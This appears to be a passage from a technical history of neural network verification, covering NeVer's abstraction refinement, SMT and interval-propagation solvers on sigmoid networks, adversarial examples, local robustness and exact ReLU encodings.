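The number of variables grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the time grows much faster. The first tenfold reduction of p multiplies the time by more than 200, and the second by more than 3,000. Proving a property that requires p = 0.005 would take at least a day on a network with three hidden nodes.

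decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* objects that anyone who needs outputs in a fixed range can clamp them, replacing any prediction above 0.35 with 0.35. Clamping does remove the need to prove this property, but a clamped prediction can still be badly wrong. In one configuration that NeVer found, the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17, so clamping would leave an error of 18 centimetres. The violation is useful mainly as a sign that the network has not learned that part of the input region. The review also points out that ordinary geometry gives the exact position of the tip, so the arm did not need a neural network.

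### Repair by retraining

Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples to improve the network. A spurious counterexample is an input at which a slightly less precise version of the network would violate the output bounds, though the real network does not. They guessed that the real network is often weak at such inputs and that training on them would help.

In the first experiment, they took the counterexample from the first round of the check at ±0.575, the configuration with the prediction of 0.484. They obtained the correct position from the simulator, added the example to the 141 and trained a new network, which NeVer proved safe at ±0.4. They also trained ten control networks, each with one random input and its correct position added instead. The tightest ranges they could prove for these lay between ±0.47 and ±0.6. Adding a second counterexample brought the proved range down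 to ±0.355, almost the desired one, while the tightest proved ranges for ten new control networks lay only between ±0.4 and ±0.56.

The controls varied widely, which shows that retraining alone changes the provable range a good deal, so one improved network would prove little. But the network trained on the counterexample was the best of eleven both times, which would happen by chance about once in 121 attempts if the choice of input made no difference. This is fairly good evidence that the counterexample helped for this arm and this training set, though the researchers tried no others in the paper and had no theoretical explanation.

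This repair needs a simulator or some other source of correct answers, and users often train a network because they have none. Pulina and Tacchella therefore automated it within the loop. After each spurious counterexample, NeVer adds the input to the training set with the network's own output as its label, trains a new network, and shrinks p as before. With this change, NeVer proved the bound ±0.45 in three rounds and about three seconds. It reported ±0.425 as unsafe after 13 rounds, because retraining stops as soon as NeVer finds a real violation.

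When a network is retrained on its own outputs, the labels still carry some information. A counterexample is spurious only if the real output is inside the limits, so every added label is an allowed value at an input where the abstract network's output exceeded them. The label can still be wrong. With limits of ±0.575, the prediction of 0.484 is allowed even though it is off by more than 30 centimetres. Automatic repair would train the next network to repeat this error, which would make the output range safe without improving the predictions.

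Refining the abstraction also mattered. With p fixed at 0.5, repair alone also reached ±0.45, but it took 36 rounds and 59 seconds. By then the added examples amounted to about a quarter of the original training set, and Pulina and Tacchella warn of overfitting. Retraining with a single added example sometimes left NeVer unable to prove limits it had proved before, so a repaired network needs a new proof even if its predecessor was safe.

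### Abstraction refinement after NeVer

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, calls their 2010 paper a "seminal contribution" from which the field started. Ehlers, however, objected that the approach works only for networks far too small for most practical applications.

Part of the difficulty was that HySAT received the sigmoid as a long list of steps. Pulina and Tacchella later compared how other SMT solvers handled such encodings. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022), Grundt, Jurj and colleagues gave iSAT, HySAT's successor, a dedicated procedure that narrows intervals directly through the sigmoid, so the user no longer has to choose a step length.

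For ReLU networks, abstraction has a different aim, which is to reduce the number of ReLUs, because that number makes verification difficult. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) does this by merging nodes into a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. Suppose x lies between 0 and 0.4 and the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x). Merging the two nodes and keeping the larger weight gives 2 × ReLU(x), which is never smaller. To prove that the output stays below 0.75, the verifier first tries the merged network, which reaches 0.8 at x = 0.4. The original gives only 0.72 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier splits the merged node again. In a large network, the counterexample helps to decide which nodes to split, so this is CEGAR in the strict sense. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification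 via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025) continues this work, basing the abstraction on how similar neurons are.

Pulina and Tacchella returned to the subject with NeVer2, a tool for designing, training and verifying networks. *NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) still requires the abstract network to contain every real output, but replaces intervals with star sets. A star set is a region bounded by linear constraints, so unlike a box it can represent dependencies between nodes. At an unstable ReLU, NeVer2 can either split the star set into one part for each phase, which is exact, or enclose the ReLU in a triangle, which is a linear relaxation. The complete mode splits at every unstable ReLU, the over-approximate mode uses only the triangle, and the mixed mode splits for at most one neuron in each layer, the one with the widest bounds. NeVer2 can thus refine a single neuron,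 whereas NeVer used one p for the entire network.

Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether counterexamples are a good guide to which neurons to split. They used nine combinations of a network and a property from the ACAS Xu benchmark. The property was true in all nine, but the over-approximate mode could not prove it. The guided method looks for an input whose real output is close to an output of the abstract network that violates the property. It then estimates how much each neuron contributes to that real output and splits the neurons with the highest estimates.

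The mixed mode, which uses no counterexample, proved all nine cases. The two guided versions search for an input at random, so the researchers ran each ten times per case. One succeeded in 58 of the 90 runs and the other in 55, although every method refined six neurons. Demarchi and Guidotti think the mixed mode does better because it chooses neurons layer by layer, after seeing the effect of the splits in earlier layers, while the guided versions choose all six in advance. The guided versions refine only once, so the experiment does not test a full CEGAR loop, but it gives some support to the simpler choice that Pulina and Tacchella made in 2010.

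Demarchi and colleagues report that, on a larger set of 499 verification problems with a limit of 15 minutes each, the over-approximate mode solved 179, the mixed mode 196 and the complete mode 332. The first two figures include only proofs, because a failed proof in these modes may be a false alarm. Some benchmarks consist entirely of violated properties, so neither mode could solve any of the problems in them. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 482, even though it could not express the preconditions of 15 problems.

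The developers have since returned to refinement. According to NeVerTools' *Command-line interface*, NeVer2's newer algorithm adds an abstraction-refinement search and a faster way of computing bounds. The developers used this algorithm in the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost and publish the final tests only after participants have fixed their settings (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

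Precise refinement still takes extra computation. Hjort and Rezine cut along the boundary between a neuron's phases, which places the cuts much more precisely than halving an input range. On the ACAS Xu networks, their tool DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an established tool that halves ranges, in about 94 per cent of cases. In one case DCut needed 17,532 and ReluVal needed 621,592. But DCut has to solve linear programs to place its cuts, and it was faster in only about 12 per cent of cases.

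These tools all depend on a correct abstraction too, and the missing factor in NeVer's formula shows how easy it is to make an error. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2026) separates the proof that the abstract network has the property, which some existing verifiers can already produce, from the proof that the abstraction is sound for the original network. It proposes what it describes as the first method for producing a formal proof of soundness, and presents the work as preliminary.

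## SMT solvers on sigmoid networks, 2011 to 2015

NeVer used a single solver, HySAT, which slowed down badly as the boxes around the sigmoid shrank. Another solver might have performed better. The annual SMT competition showed that solvers were improving steadily, and Pulina and Tacchella (2012) tested the leading ones on encodings of MLPs in *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*. Their 2011 comparison, which cites HySAT, CVC3, MathSAT and the arithmetic procedure behind Yices, had already found that the encodings were hard for the best solvers available, which limited what anyone could verify in practice.

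According to the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, the 2012 evaluation also went beyond fixed output limits to cover local invariance, which restricts a property to part of the input region, and global sensitivity. A sensitivity property limits how much the output may change when the input changes slightly. If it has to hold across the whole region, the query compares two arbitrary inputs and needs two copies of the network, which adds to the difficulty of an already hard problem. According to the survey, the networks had activation functions "in the order of tens", and the encoding hardly scales to the networks people use now.

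### Why boxes are hard for a solver

Each hidden node in NeVer's abstract network must be in one of several boxes. A step length of 0.5 gives ten boxes, eight for the steps between −2 and 2 and one for the flat part at each end. Three hidden nodes can therefore be in 1,000 combinations of boxes, and 20 hidden nodes in 10²⁰. Twenty ReLUs, with two phases each, have only about a million combinations. A shorter step length makes the abstraction more precise but increases the number of combinations. With a step length of 0.05, each node has 178 boxes, and three nodes have more than five million combinations.

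Once every node has a box, only linear constraints remain, so simplex can easily check any single combination of boxes. The difficulty is that the SAT solver may have to generate many combinations.

Conflict clauses reduce this number only to a limited extent. The network from the previous section has output σ(x) + σ(−x). With x between −1 and 1 and a step length of 0.5, each hidden node has four possible boxes, which makes 16 pairs. Only four of these pairs can occur (ignoring points on the edges of boxes), because one node's input is the negative of the other's. The SAT solver finds the impossible pairs only when simplex rejects them, and a clause that excludes one pair leaves the neighbouring pair open. With a step length of 0.05, 1,560 of the 1,600 pairs are impossible. An encoding can share bounds between neighbouring boxes so that one clause excludes several pairs, but the solver still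 has to find by trial and error how the nodes depend on each other.

Networks with piecewise linear activation functions have the same difficulty in a milder form. Ehlers cites the 2012 evaluation and the Reluplex paper for the observation that SMT solvers go through many combinations of phases before reaching an answer.

### Interval constraint propagation

In 2015, *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, used iSAT3, a successor to HySAT that accepts exponentials, sines and cosines directly, so the network could be encoded without boxes. iSAT3 works by interval constraint propagation, which keeps an interval for every variable and repeatedly removes parts of it that cannot belong to a solution. HySAT, the solver NeVer used, also uses interval constraint propagation, but NeVer gave it a formula that contained boxes.

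iSAT3 first breaks every formula into primitive constraints, each with a single operation, and adds a helper variable for each intermediate result. It has no division, so the sigmoid y = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) becomes y × (1 + e^(−z)) = 1, which the solver breaks down further into an exponential, an addition and a multiplication. It then narrows intervals through each primitive constraint in every direction.

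Suppose that a sigmoid's input z lies between −1 and 1 and its output y between 0.6 and 1. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.731, so y can be at most 0.731. The sigmoid reaches 0.6 at 0.405, so z must be at least 0.405. The intervals for z and y therefore shrink from [−1, 1] and [0.6, 1] to [0.405, 1] and [0.6, 0.731] without excluding any solutions.

Repeated narrowing can prove a property outright. NeVer needed eleven rounds to show that σ(x) + σ(−x) stays below 1.1 for x between −1 and 1. Interval propagation starts from the negated claim, that the sum is at least 1.1:

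1. Each sigmoid is at most 0.731, so the other must be at least 0.369. This confines x to the range from −0.537 to 0.537.
2. On that range each sigmoid is at most 0.631, so the other must be at least 0.469, and x lies between −0.124 and 0.124.
3. Now each sigmoid is at most 0.531, so the other must be at least 0.569. The first sigmoid requires x to be at least 0.278 and the second requires it to be at most −0.278, so the query is UNSAT.

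Interval propagation handles one operation at a time, whereas Thrun's validity interval analysis used linear programming on a whole layer of weights. Each propagation step takes much less computation but uses less information, so the intervals often stop shrinking before the solver has an answer. iSAT3 then makes a decision, as a SAT solver does. It can split an interval, continue with one half, and derive a conflict clause if that half is impossible.

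The solver also needs rules for stopping, because intervals can shrink forever by smaller and smaller amounts. It discards any new bound that improves too little on the old one, and it doesn't split intervals narrower than a minimum width. If a small box of values remains, iSAT3 returns it as a candidate solution, in which each primitive constraint is satisfiable on its own but all of them together may not be. iSAT3 would return such a candidate for the claim that σ(x) + σ(−x) never exceeds 1, on which NeVer's loop never ends, because on any interval for x, however narrow, separate bounds on the two sigmoids allow a sum slightly above 1. An UNSAT answer is still reliable, because the solver rounds every bound outwards. The method is therefore sound but not exact, like NeVer.

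### A network that balances a pole

Scheibler and colleagues also studied a network that controls a machine and so affects its own later inputs, whereas Pulina and Tacchella had checked a network on its own. A force that is harmless now may lead to a state from which the machine cannot recover, and checking that the output stays within limits at a single moment does not detect this.

Their example was the cart-pole, a standard exercise in control theory. A cart moves left and right on a rail with a pole hinged on top. The pole starts almost upright, and the cart has to reach a certain part of the rail without letting the pole fall. An MLP with two hidden layers takes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and returns the force to apply to the cart.

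The researchers used bounded model checking, which asks whether a system can reach an unsafe state in a given number of steps. If next(s) is the state that follows s, the query for k steps is

s₀ is an allowed starting state, s₁ = next(s₀), …, sₖ = next(sₖ₋₁), and sₖ is unsafe

A SAT answer is a sequence of states that ends in an unsafe state. An UNSAT answer means that the system cannot be in an unsafe state at step k, and the user has to run the solver again for other values of k. The results don't show whether the system is safe at steps beyond the largest k tried.

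Writing out every step in this way is called unrolling. Each step needs its own copy of the network, which computes the force from the current state, and of the physics, which computes the next state from the force. iSAT3 does not support differential equations, so Scheibler and colleagues reused the numerical approximation from the training simulator. This approximation divides each 20-millisecond step into ten smaller ones and calculates the accelerations four times in each. Because iSAT3 also lacks loops, they had to write out the ten repetitions, which produced more than 400 constraints.

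Because of this approximation, an UNSAT answer proves a property only of the simulated cart. Outward rounding accounts for the solver's rounding errors but not for the difference between the simulator and a real pole.

The direct translation soon failed. The solver discarded small improvements to bounds, including some it needed later, and relaxing this rule would have created millions of new bounds to store. It also processed constraints in an inefficient order, often calculating a value just before one of its inputs changed and then having to calculate it again.

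Scheibler and colleagues therefore added five functions to the solver, one to calculate the network's force and four to calculate the parts of the next state. The functions handled the intermediate results internally, so the solver had only five variables to consider at each step. The team tested both versions with a limit of 15 minutes and about 8 gigabytes of memory. The simple property concerns which states the system can reach from a given range, so the solver mostly reasons forwards. The complex property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which requires much reasoning from outputs back to inputs.

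| Property | Steps | Direct translation | With the added functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 2.07 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| Simple | 3 | 660 seconds | 0.40 seconds |
| Simple | 4 | out of time | 0.43 seconds |
| Simple | 500 | out of memory | 75 seconds |
| Complex | 2 | 78 seconds | 0.48 seconds |
| Complex | 3 | out of time | 0.98 seconds |
| Complex | 10 | out of time | 1.74 seconds |

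The speed-up is very large, but runs for the complex property, which is closer to what a safety argument needs, cover at most ten steps, or a fifth of a second of simulated motion. Runs for the other property reach 500 steps, or ten seconds. The researchers attribute this limit to the network's nested exponentials, which make it very hard to work out inputs from outputs. They report only running times and numbers of variables, so readers cannot tell whether the controller was safe or how many runs ended with only a candidate solution.

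Long sequences also required higher numerical precision. Outward rounding widens every interval slightly, and over hundreds of steps the excess accumulates until the bounds are useless. For 500 steps, double precision was no longer enough, and the solver had to calculate with 1,024 bits.

The more general lesson was that a solver does much better with knowledge of the problem built into it. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, drew the same conclusion from their work on Reluplex and advised against treating SMT solvers as black boxes.

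### Boxes against the real sigmoid

Grundt and colleagues compared interval propagation with boxes in 2022, which the cart-pole study had not done. They used iSAT and three encodings of the sigmoid. The compositional encoding builds the sigmoid from an exponential and simpler operations. The dedicated encoding uses their new sigmoid procedure, which works like the example with 0.405 and 0.731. The approximating encoding replaces the curve with 34 fixed boxes, of which 32 are 0.5 wide and the other two cover everything below −8 and above 8.

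The test networks gave braking advice to a train following another on the same track. The researchers trained 16 networks, with between 24 and 500 hidden nodes, and ran four queries on each with a limit of four hours per run:

| Encoding | Runs finished, out of 64 | Total time, counting unfinished runs as four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | 36 | 4.87 days |
| Compositional | 32 | 5.74 days |
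| Approximating | 26 | 7.14 days |

On many queries the boxes took about ten times as long as the dedicated encoding, although on some they were much faster. They also gave poorer answers. In one scenario the trains are so close and the rear one so fast that the correct advice is always to brake. With either of the other encodings, the solver proved this for two networks. With the boxes it proved this for none, returning a candidate solution for one of those two networks and running out of time on the other.

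Grundt and colleagues suspect that the boxes add too many Boolean choices, which would agree with the counting argument above, but they had not tested this. The experiment also did not reproduce NeVer exactly, because its boxes kept a fixed width and were not refined after a candidate solution. Still, the result makes it doubtful that Pulina and Tacchella's encoding suited a solver like HySAT.

The advantage of the dedicated procedure over the compositional encoding is less certain. In a harder test on the 16 train networks, the dedicated procedure proved six safe and the compositional encoding proved two. On handwritten digits they performed almost the same, with 119 proofs against 118 in 360 queries. Grundt and colleagues wonder whether the helper variables in the compositional encoding sometimes help by giving the solver more places to split.

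Some of iSAT's running time was unrelated to sigmoids. The solver parsed each of the many weighted sums in a neural network as a deeply nested expression, adding one term at a time, so its preparation time grew exponentially with the number of terms. Grouping the terms into a balanced tree sped up preparation and, to the researchers' surprise, solving too. Earlier failures of general-purpose solvers may be partly due to such details, not just to the mathematics of the problem.

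### How large the networks were

Later papers give very different sizes for the networks of this period, partly because they refer to different studies and partly because they count different things. Ehlers says Pulina and Tacchella used networks with 6 nodes in 2010. Their robot arm network had six inputs, three hidden nodes and one output, so the figure matches only the number of inputs. Kuper and colleagues cite the same paper for "fewer than ten neurons". This is right if only the hidden and output nodes count as neurons, but with the inputs there are exactly ten. They also say this was the limit "until recently", which overlooks the 2012 evaluation.

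Katz and colleagues cite that evaluation in the Reluplex paper when they put the limit at 20 hidden nodes. This fits the survey's "order of tens" and does not conflict with the smaller figures, which describe work from 2010. Grundt and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 nodes for earlier work, but this mixes two periods, because 300 is the size of the ReLU networks that Reluplex handled in 2017.

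Ehlers reports that verification in the cart-pole study was already challenging with 26 nodes. Scheibler and colleagues do not state the number of nodes, but their diagram shows five inputs (the four state values and a constant 1), two hidden layers and one output. If the 26 includes all of these, 20 were hidden. The network would then be no larger than those of 2012, but a query over ten steps contains ten copies of the network as well as the physics.

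Solvers therefore probably went from handling networks with three hidden nodes in 2010 to about 20 in 2012, and stayed there until researchers turned to ReLU networks. But the number of nodes is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the size of the input region matters too. The digit networks that Grundt and colleagues used had 588 and 1,176 hidden nodes, far more than any sigmoid network of the earlier period, and iSAT still answered about a third of the queries. Each of these queries allowed the pixels to change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and considered just one wrong digit, whereas Pulina and Tacchella had asked about every position of a robot arm.

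## Adversarial examples and the turn to local robustness

The earlier studies checked properties that came from the task, such as a robot arm's maximum reach or the requirement that a pole not fall. Image classifiers have no comparable requirement, since nobody can define their task mathematically. In 2013, however, researchers discovered that image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which a verifier can look for without such a definition.

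### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For an image x, a change r and a wrong label l, the problem is to

minimise the length of r, such that x + r gets the label l and all its pixels stay between 0 and 1

The length is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so the researchers approximated a solution with an optimisation method called L-BFGS. On every network they studied, they found a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried, usually one that people could hardly tell from the original. They called these near-copies adversarial examples.

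One of their networks, trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, misclassified about 2 per cent of ordinary test digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error to 100 per cent. Random noise of about the same size left the error at 2.2 per cent. Tests on randomly disturbed images would therefore have missed the problem almost entirely.

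Szegedy and colleagues also considered how to rule such examples out. Like Zakrzewski, they used Lipschitz constants, noting that a small enough constant guarantees that no adversarial examples exist. They calculated a bound for each of the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, far too large to prove anything useful.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the effect to the weighted sums inside a network. Suppose a sum has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.05. If every pixel changes by 0.1 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. With only ten inputs, it would grow by 0.05.

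This explanation led to a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method. It calculates for each pixel whether a higher or lower value would increase the network's training error, then shifts each pixel by the same amount ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered MNIST digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 per cent.

Training on adversarial examples reduced this type of network's error on them to 17.9 per cent, but that figure measures resistance to only one attack. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, argue that the limitations of existing defences point to a lack of verification.

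### Local robustness, output ranges and global robustness

The property that verifiers adopted is local robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a network N δ-locally-robust at an input x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀)

Here N(x) is the label that the network gives to x, ‖x − x₀‖ is a distance, and δ is the radius of the neighbourhood. The L∞ distance, the largest change to any single input, is a common choice because it turns the neighbourhood into a range for each input. A solver for linear constraints and ReLUs can also handle the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, but not Euclidean distance, which involves squares.

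The running network y = |x| can serve as a classifier that labels an input "large" when y is at least 0.5 and "small" otherwise. It labels x₀ = 0.2 "small". A radius of 0.2 covers the inputs from 0 to 0.4, so checking robustness there is the same as the second running query. That query is UNSAT, so the classifier is robust at this input and radius. It is not robust with a radius of 0.4, because the neighbourhood then includes 0.55, which is labelled "large".

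An output range, the kind of property that NeVer checked, limits the output values but does not necessarily fix the label. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, y also stays between 0.4 and 0.6, but the label changes at 0.5. Conversely, a classifier's scores can vary widely without changing which label ranks first. To set an output range, an engineer has to know which values are acceptable. Local robustness instead uses the network's own label at x₀ as the standard, so it does not show that the label is correct, and even a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

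Global robustness concerns all inputs in a region at once. It cannot simply mean local robustness everywhere. As *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out, any classifier that does something useful has inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary between labels. Katz and colleagues instead compare scores:

for all x₁ and x₂ in the region with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ, every label's score differs by less than ε

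The running example meets this condition for δ = 0.1 and any ε above 0.1, because y never changes by more than x does. Like the global sensitivity property in Pulina and Tacchella's 2012 evaluation, this definition requires two copies of the network. The larger region also leaves more ReLUs unstable. Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Researchers still disagree about the definition, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024). *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, for example, adds an extra output for inputs that the network cannot certify.

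As a compromise, Katz and colleagues proposed comparing the scores throughout a neighbourhood with those at its centre. This needs only one copy of the network and suits inputs near a boundary, but it can still be slow. They tried it at five inputs to an ACAS Xu network with a radius of 0.018. At one input, they found a change in score of at least 0.01 within 5 seconds, but needed more than ten hours on one machine to prove that no change reached 0.03. Five machines completed the proof in about two and a half hours.

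### The case for local robustness as a specification

The argument for checking local robustness has four premises:

1. Image classifiers have no written specification, so a verifier needs another property to check.
2. A sufficiently small change to an image does not change what the image shows.
3. A distance and a radius can define "sufficiently small".
4. If a network is robust at a well-chosen set of inputs, it will probably also be robust at inputs that nobody has checked.

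Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) introduced DLV in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, where they write that image classification has no formal specification "in the usual sense". Katz and colleagues recommend verifying robustness because it is desirable for every network, so engineers don't have to work out properties for each system.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences smaller than the precision of its data. An image with 8 bits per pixel, for example, discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. They limit this argument to problems with well-separated classes. If a handwritten digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, a tiny change may reasonably alter its label.

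Most studies use a radius well above the precision of the data, so somebody has to judge which changes count as small. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, arguing that people can still read the altered digits. Other researchers have used about 0.08 and 0.01. A proof for 0.01 does not cover changes of 0.25. Huang and colleagues let the user choose the region and assume that a person would give every image in it the same label.

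A single radius may not suit all inputs either. Katz and colleagues note that an input deep inside a class should tolerate larger changes than one near a boundary. A verifier can search for the largest radius at which the network is robust instead of giving a yes-or-no answer for a fixed radius, but someone still has to decide whether the radius it finds is large enough.

Distance between pixels is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn some pixels from white to black, which is the largest possible L∞ distance, although the digit looks the same. The result also depends on which distance is used. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.06 has nearly the same Euclidean length as turning three white pixels black, but the L∞ distance is 0.06 for the first change and 1 for the second. Computer vision researchers had tried comparing images by a network's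 internal features instead. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this flawed, since adversarial examples look the same to people as the original images but the network represents them very differently.

Huang and colleagues let users specify changes such as scratches or a different camera angle. However, *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"*, from the blog that had criticised NeVer's robot arm study, objects that some of the resulting "adversarial" changes may be obvious to people. Goodfellow (2018) prefers to define an adversarial example without reference to distance, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Local robustness rules out only some of these inputs, which makes a proof of it less useful, but a wrong label after an imperceptible change is still a fault.

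**Unchecked inputs.** The fourth premise is the weakest. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow (2019) calls the specification the main weakness of robustness verification because it covers only the neighbourhoods of a finite set of examples. These neighbourhoods contain infinitely many images but are a tiny part of the input space. With a radius of 0.1, the neighbourhood of one MNIST digit fills at most 0.2^784 of the space, or about 1 part in 10^548. Comparing volumes exaggerates the problem, since nearly all of the space is meaningless noise. Even so, a new photograph will almost never fall inside a neighbourhood that has already been checked.

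Random sampling helps somewhat, as in Zakrzewski's randomized tests. If 300 randomly chosen images are all robust, one can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of images from the same source are robust, but this estimate no longer applies if the camera or the surroundings change. Another option is to verify each new input as it arrives, but *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) notes that checking even one neighbourhood takes considerable time.

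### Bastani and colleagues' linear programs

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues sought a more objective measure of robustness. Researchers often retrained a network on adversarial examples from one attack, then used the same attack to show that it had improved. The network might have learned to resist only that attack.

Their measure, pointwise robustness, is the L∞ distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. To calculate it exactly, a solver needs constraints with an "or" for every ReLU, which Bastani and colleagues considered intractable. They removed the "or"s as follows:

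1. Run the network on the chosen input and record the phase of each ReLU.
2. Add constraints that keep every ReLU in that phase. The network is linear on the region that remains.
3. Require the label with the second-highest score at the original input to score at least as high as every other label.
4. Use linear programming to find the closest input that meets these constraints.

The paper's formula for the second step swaps the equations for the active and inactive phases, although the ReLU constraint just above it is correct. The solver starts with only the equations and adds inequalities when a solution violates them. This reduced the time per MNIST image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

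In the running example, the input 0.2 makes ReLU(x) active and ReLU(−x) inactive, so its linear region is x ≥ 0. The closest "large" input in that region is 0.5, and the method correctly returns a distance of 0.3.

The method misses the nearest adversarial example if it is in another linear region. Suppose the weight from the second hidden node to the output is 4 instead of 1, so that y = −4x for negative x. Inputs of −0.125 and below are then "large". The nearest of these is 0.225 away from x₀ = 0.1, but the method searches only x ≥ 0 and returns a distance of 0.4. Taking this as proof of robustness within a radius of 0.3 would be a mistake.

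The estimate can therefore be too high but never too low. Considering only one rival label can also make it too high. An adversarial example found by the search is real, unless rounding to whole pixel values changes the result, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Sound but incomplete verifiers can prove that none exists, but when they fail to do so, an adversarial example may or may not exist.

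Katz and colleagues made a similar criticism in the Reluplex paper, describing the method as limited to small neighbourhoods in which no ReLU changes phase. They also thought it unclear what happens when a ReLU is exactly on the boundary between phases at the chosen input. In fact, the method picks one phase and then ignores adversarial examples on the other side.

As an estimate, the method was a clear improvement. Bastani and colleagues compared it with L-BFGS on LeNet, an MNIST network with 99 per cent accuracy. They counted how many test images had an adversarial example within 20 levels on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and repeated this after two rounds of retraining on examples from each method:

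| Network | Share found with L-BFGS | Share found with linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on linear programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

In the original network, L-BFGS found less than a fifth as many vulnerable images as Bastani and colleagues' own method, and the fast gradient sign method found just one in 10,000. Retraining on L-BFGS examples reduced the L-BFGS figure by a quarter but hardly changed the figure from their own method. Bastani and colleagues conclude that this retrained network had overfitted to one attack. The same may be partly true of the network they retrained on their own examples, because the fall from 7.15 to 5.03 per cent was measured with the method that supplied those examples. L-BFGS showed a much smaller improvement.

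They also tested a 23-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It classified 91 per cent of test images correctly, but the method found an adversarial example within 20 levels for 61.5 per cent of images, at an average distance of only 2.82. Retraining reduced the share to 59.6 per cent. The method can miss adversarial examples but doesn't report false ones, so the true shares are at least this high, and only an exact verifier could determine how much higher.

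### Whether adversarial examples redirected verification

The first tools for larger networks appeared within four years of the discovery of adversarial examples, and their developers cited it. DLV checks only robustness near a given image. *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* records one reaction from the time. Its author had found NeVer's output ranges "a bit boring" and was excited about robustness, but was disappointed that DLV could check only one input and its surroundings at a time.

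Reluplex fits this account less well. Katz and colleagues cite adversarial examples as a motivation, but most of their experiments concern the advice that the ACAS Xu networks give to aircraft. Apart from a comparison with other solvers, they checked ten properties of this advice, in 171 property-network pairs. They ran only 25 local robustness queries, testing five inputs to one network at five radii each.

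One advisory property covers the network's entire input range, while 84 of the 171 checks concern an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost directly ahead. Even these narrow regions describe a flight situation, whereas a robustness query starts from a single input. Aircraft engineers could specify such properties because they already knew what advice to expect from the networks, which were meant to replace a look-up table.

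Pulina and Tacchella included sensitivity to small input changes in their 2012 evaluation, before adversarial examples were discovered. Adversarial examples gave researchers a strong reason to study this sensitivity and a property they could check on any classifier, but Reluplex would have had many other properties to verify without them. The field focused more on robustness after Reluplex. Katz and colleagues devoted their follow-up paper to it in September 2017, and according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), most verification research still uses local robustness as its specification.

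## Writing a ReLU network as exact constraints

When Pulina and Tacchella checked a sigmoid network, the solver worked on a coarse model of it, so a SAT answer could be a false alarm. A ReLU network needs no such model, because each ReLU follows one of two straight lines, and linear constraints can describe both exactly. Apart from rounding, any violation a solver finds using these constraints is also a violation in the real network.

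Bastani and colleagues published an exact encoding in 2016, before Reluplex. For a ReLU with input z and output r, they write

(z < 0 and r = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and r = z)

The weighted sums become ordinary equations, and a few inequalities require the chosen label to have the highest score. The paper includes a theorem that the constraints have a solution for a given input and label exactly when the network gives that input that label. (If two labels tie for the highest score, the constraints accept either.)

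Smooth activation functions cannot be written as exact constraints in this way. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) encode ReLUs exactly but approximate the S-shaped function tan⁻¹ with an error of up to 0.0038. This error carries over into later layers, so their results for networks that use tan⁻¹ are approximate.

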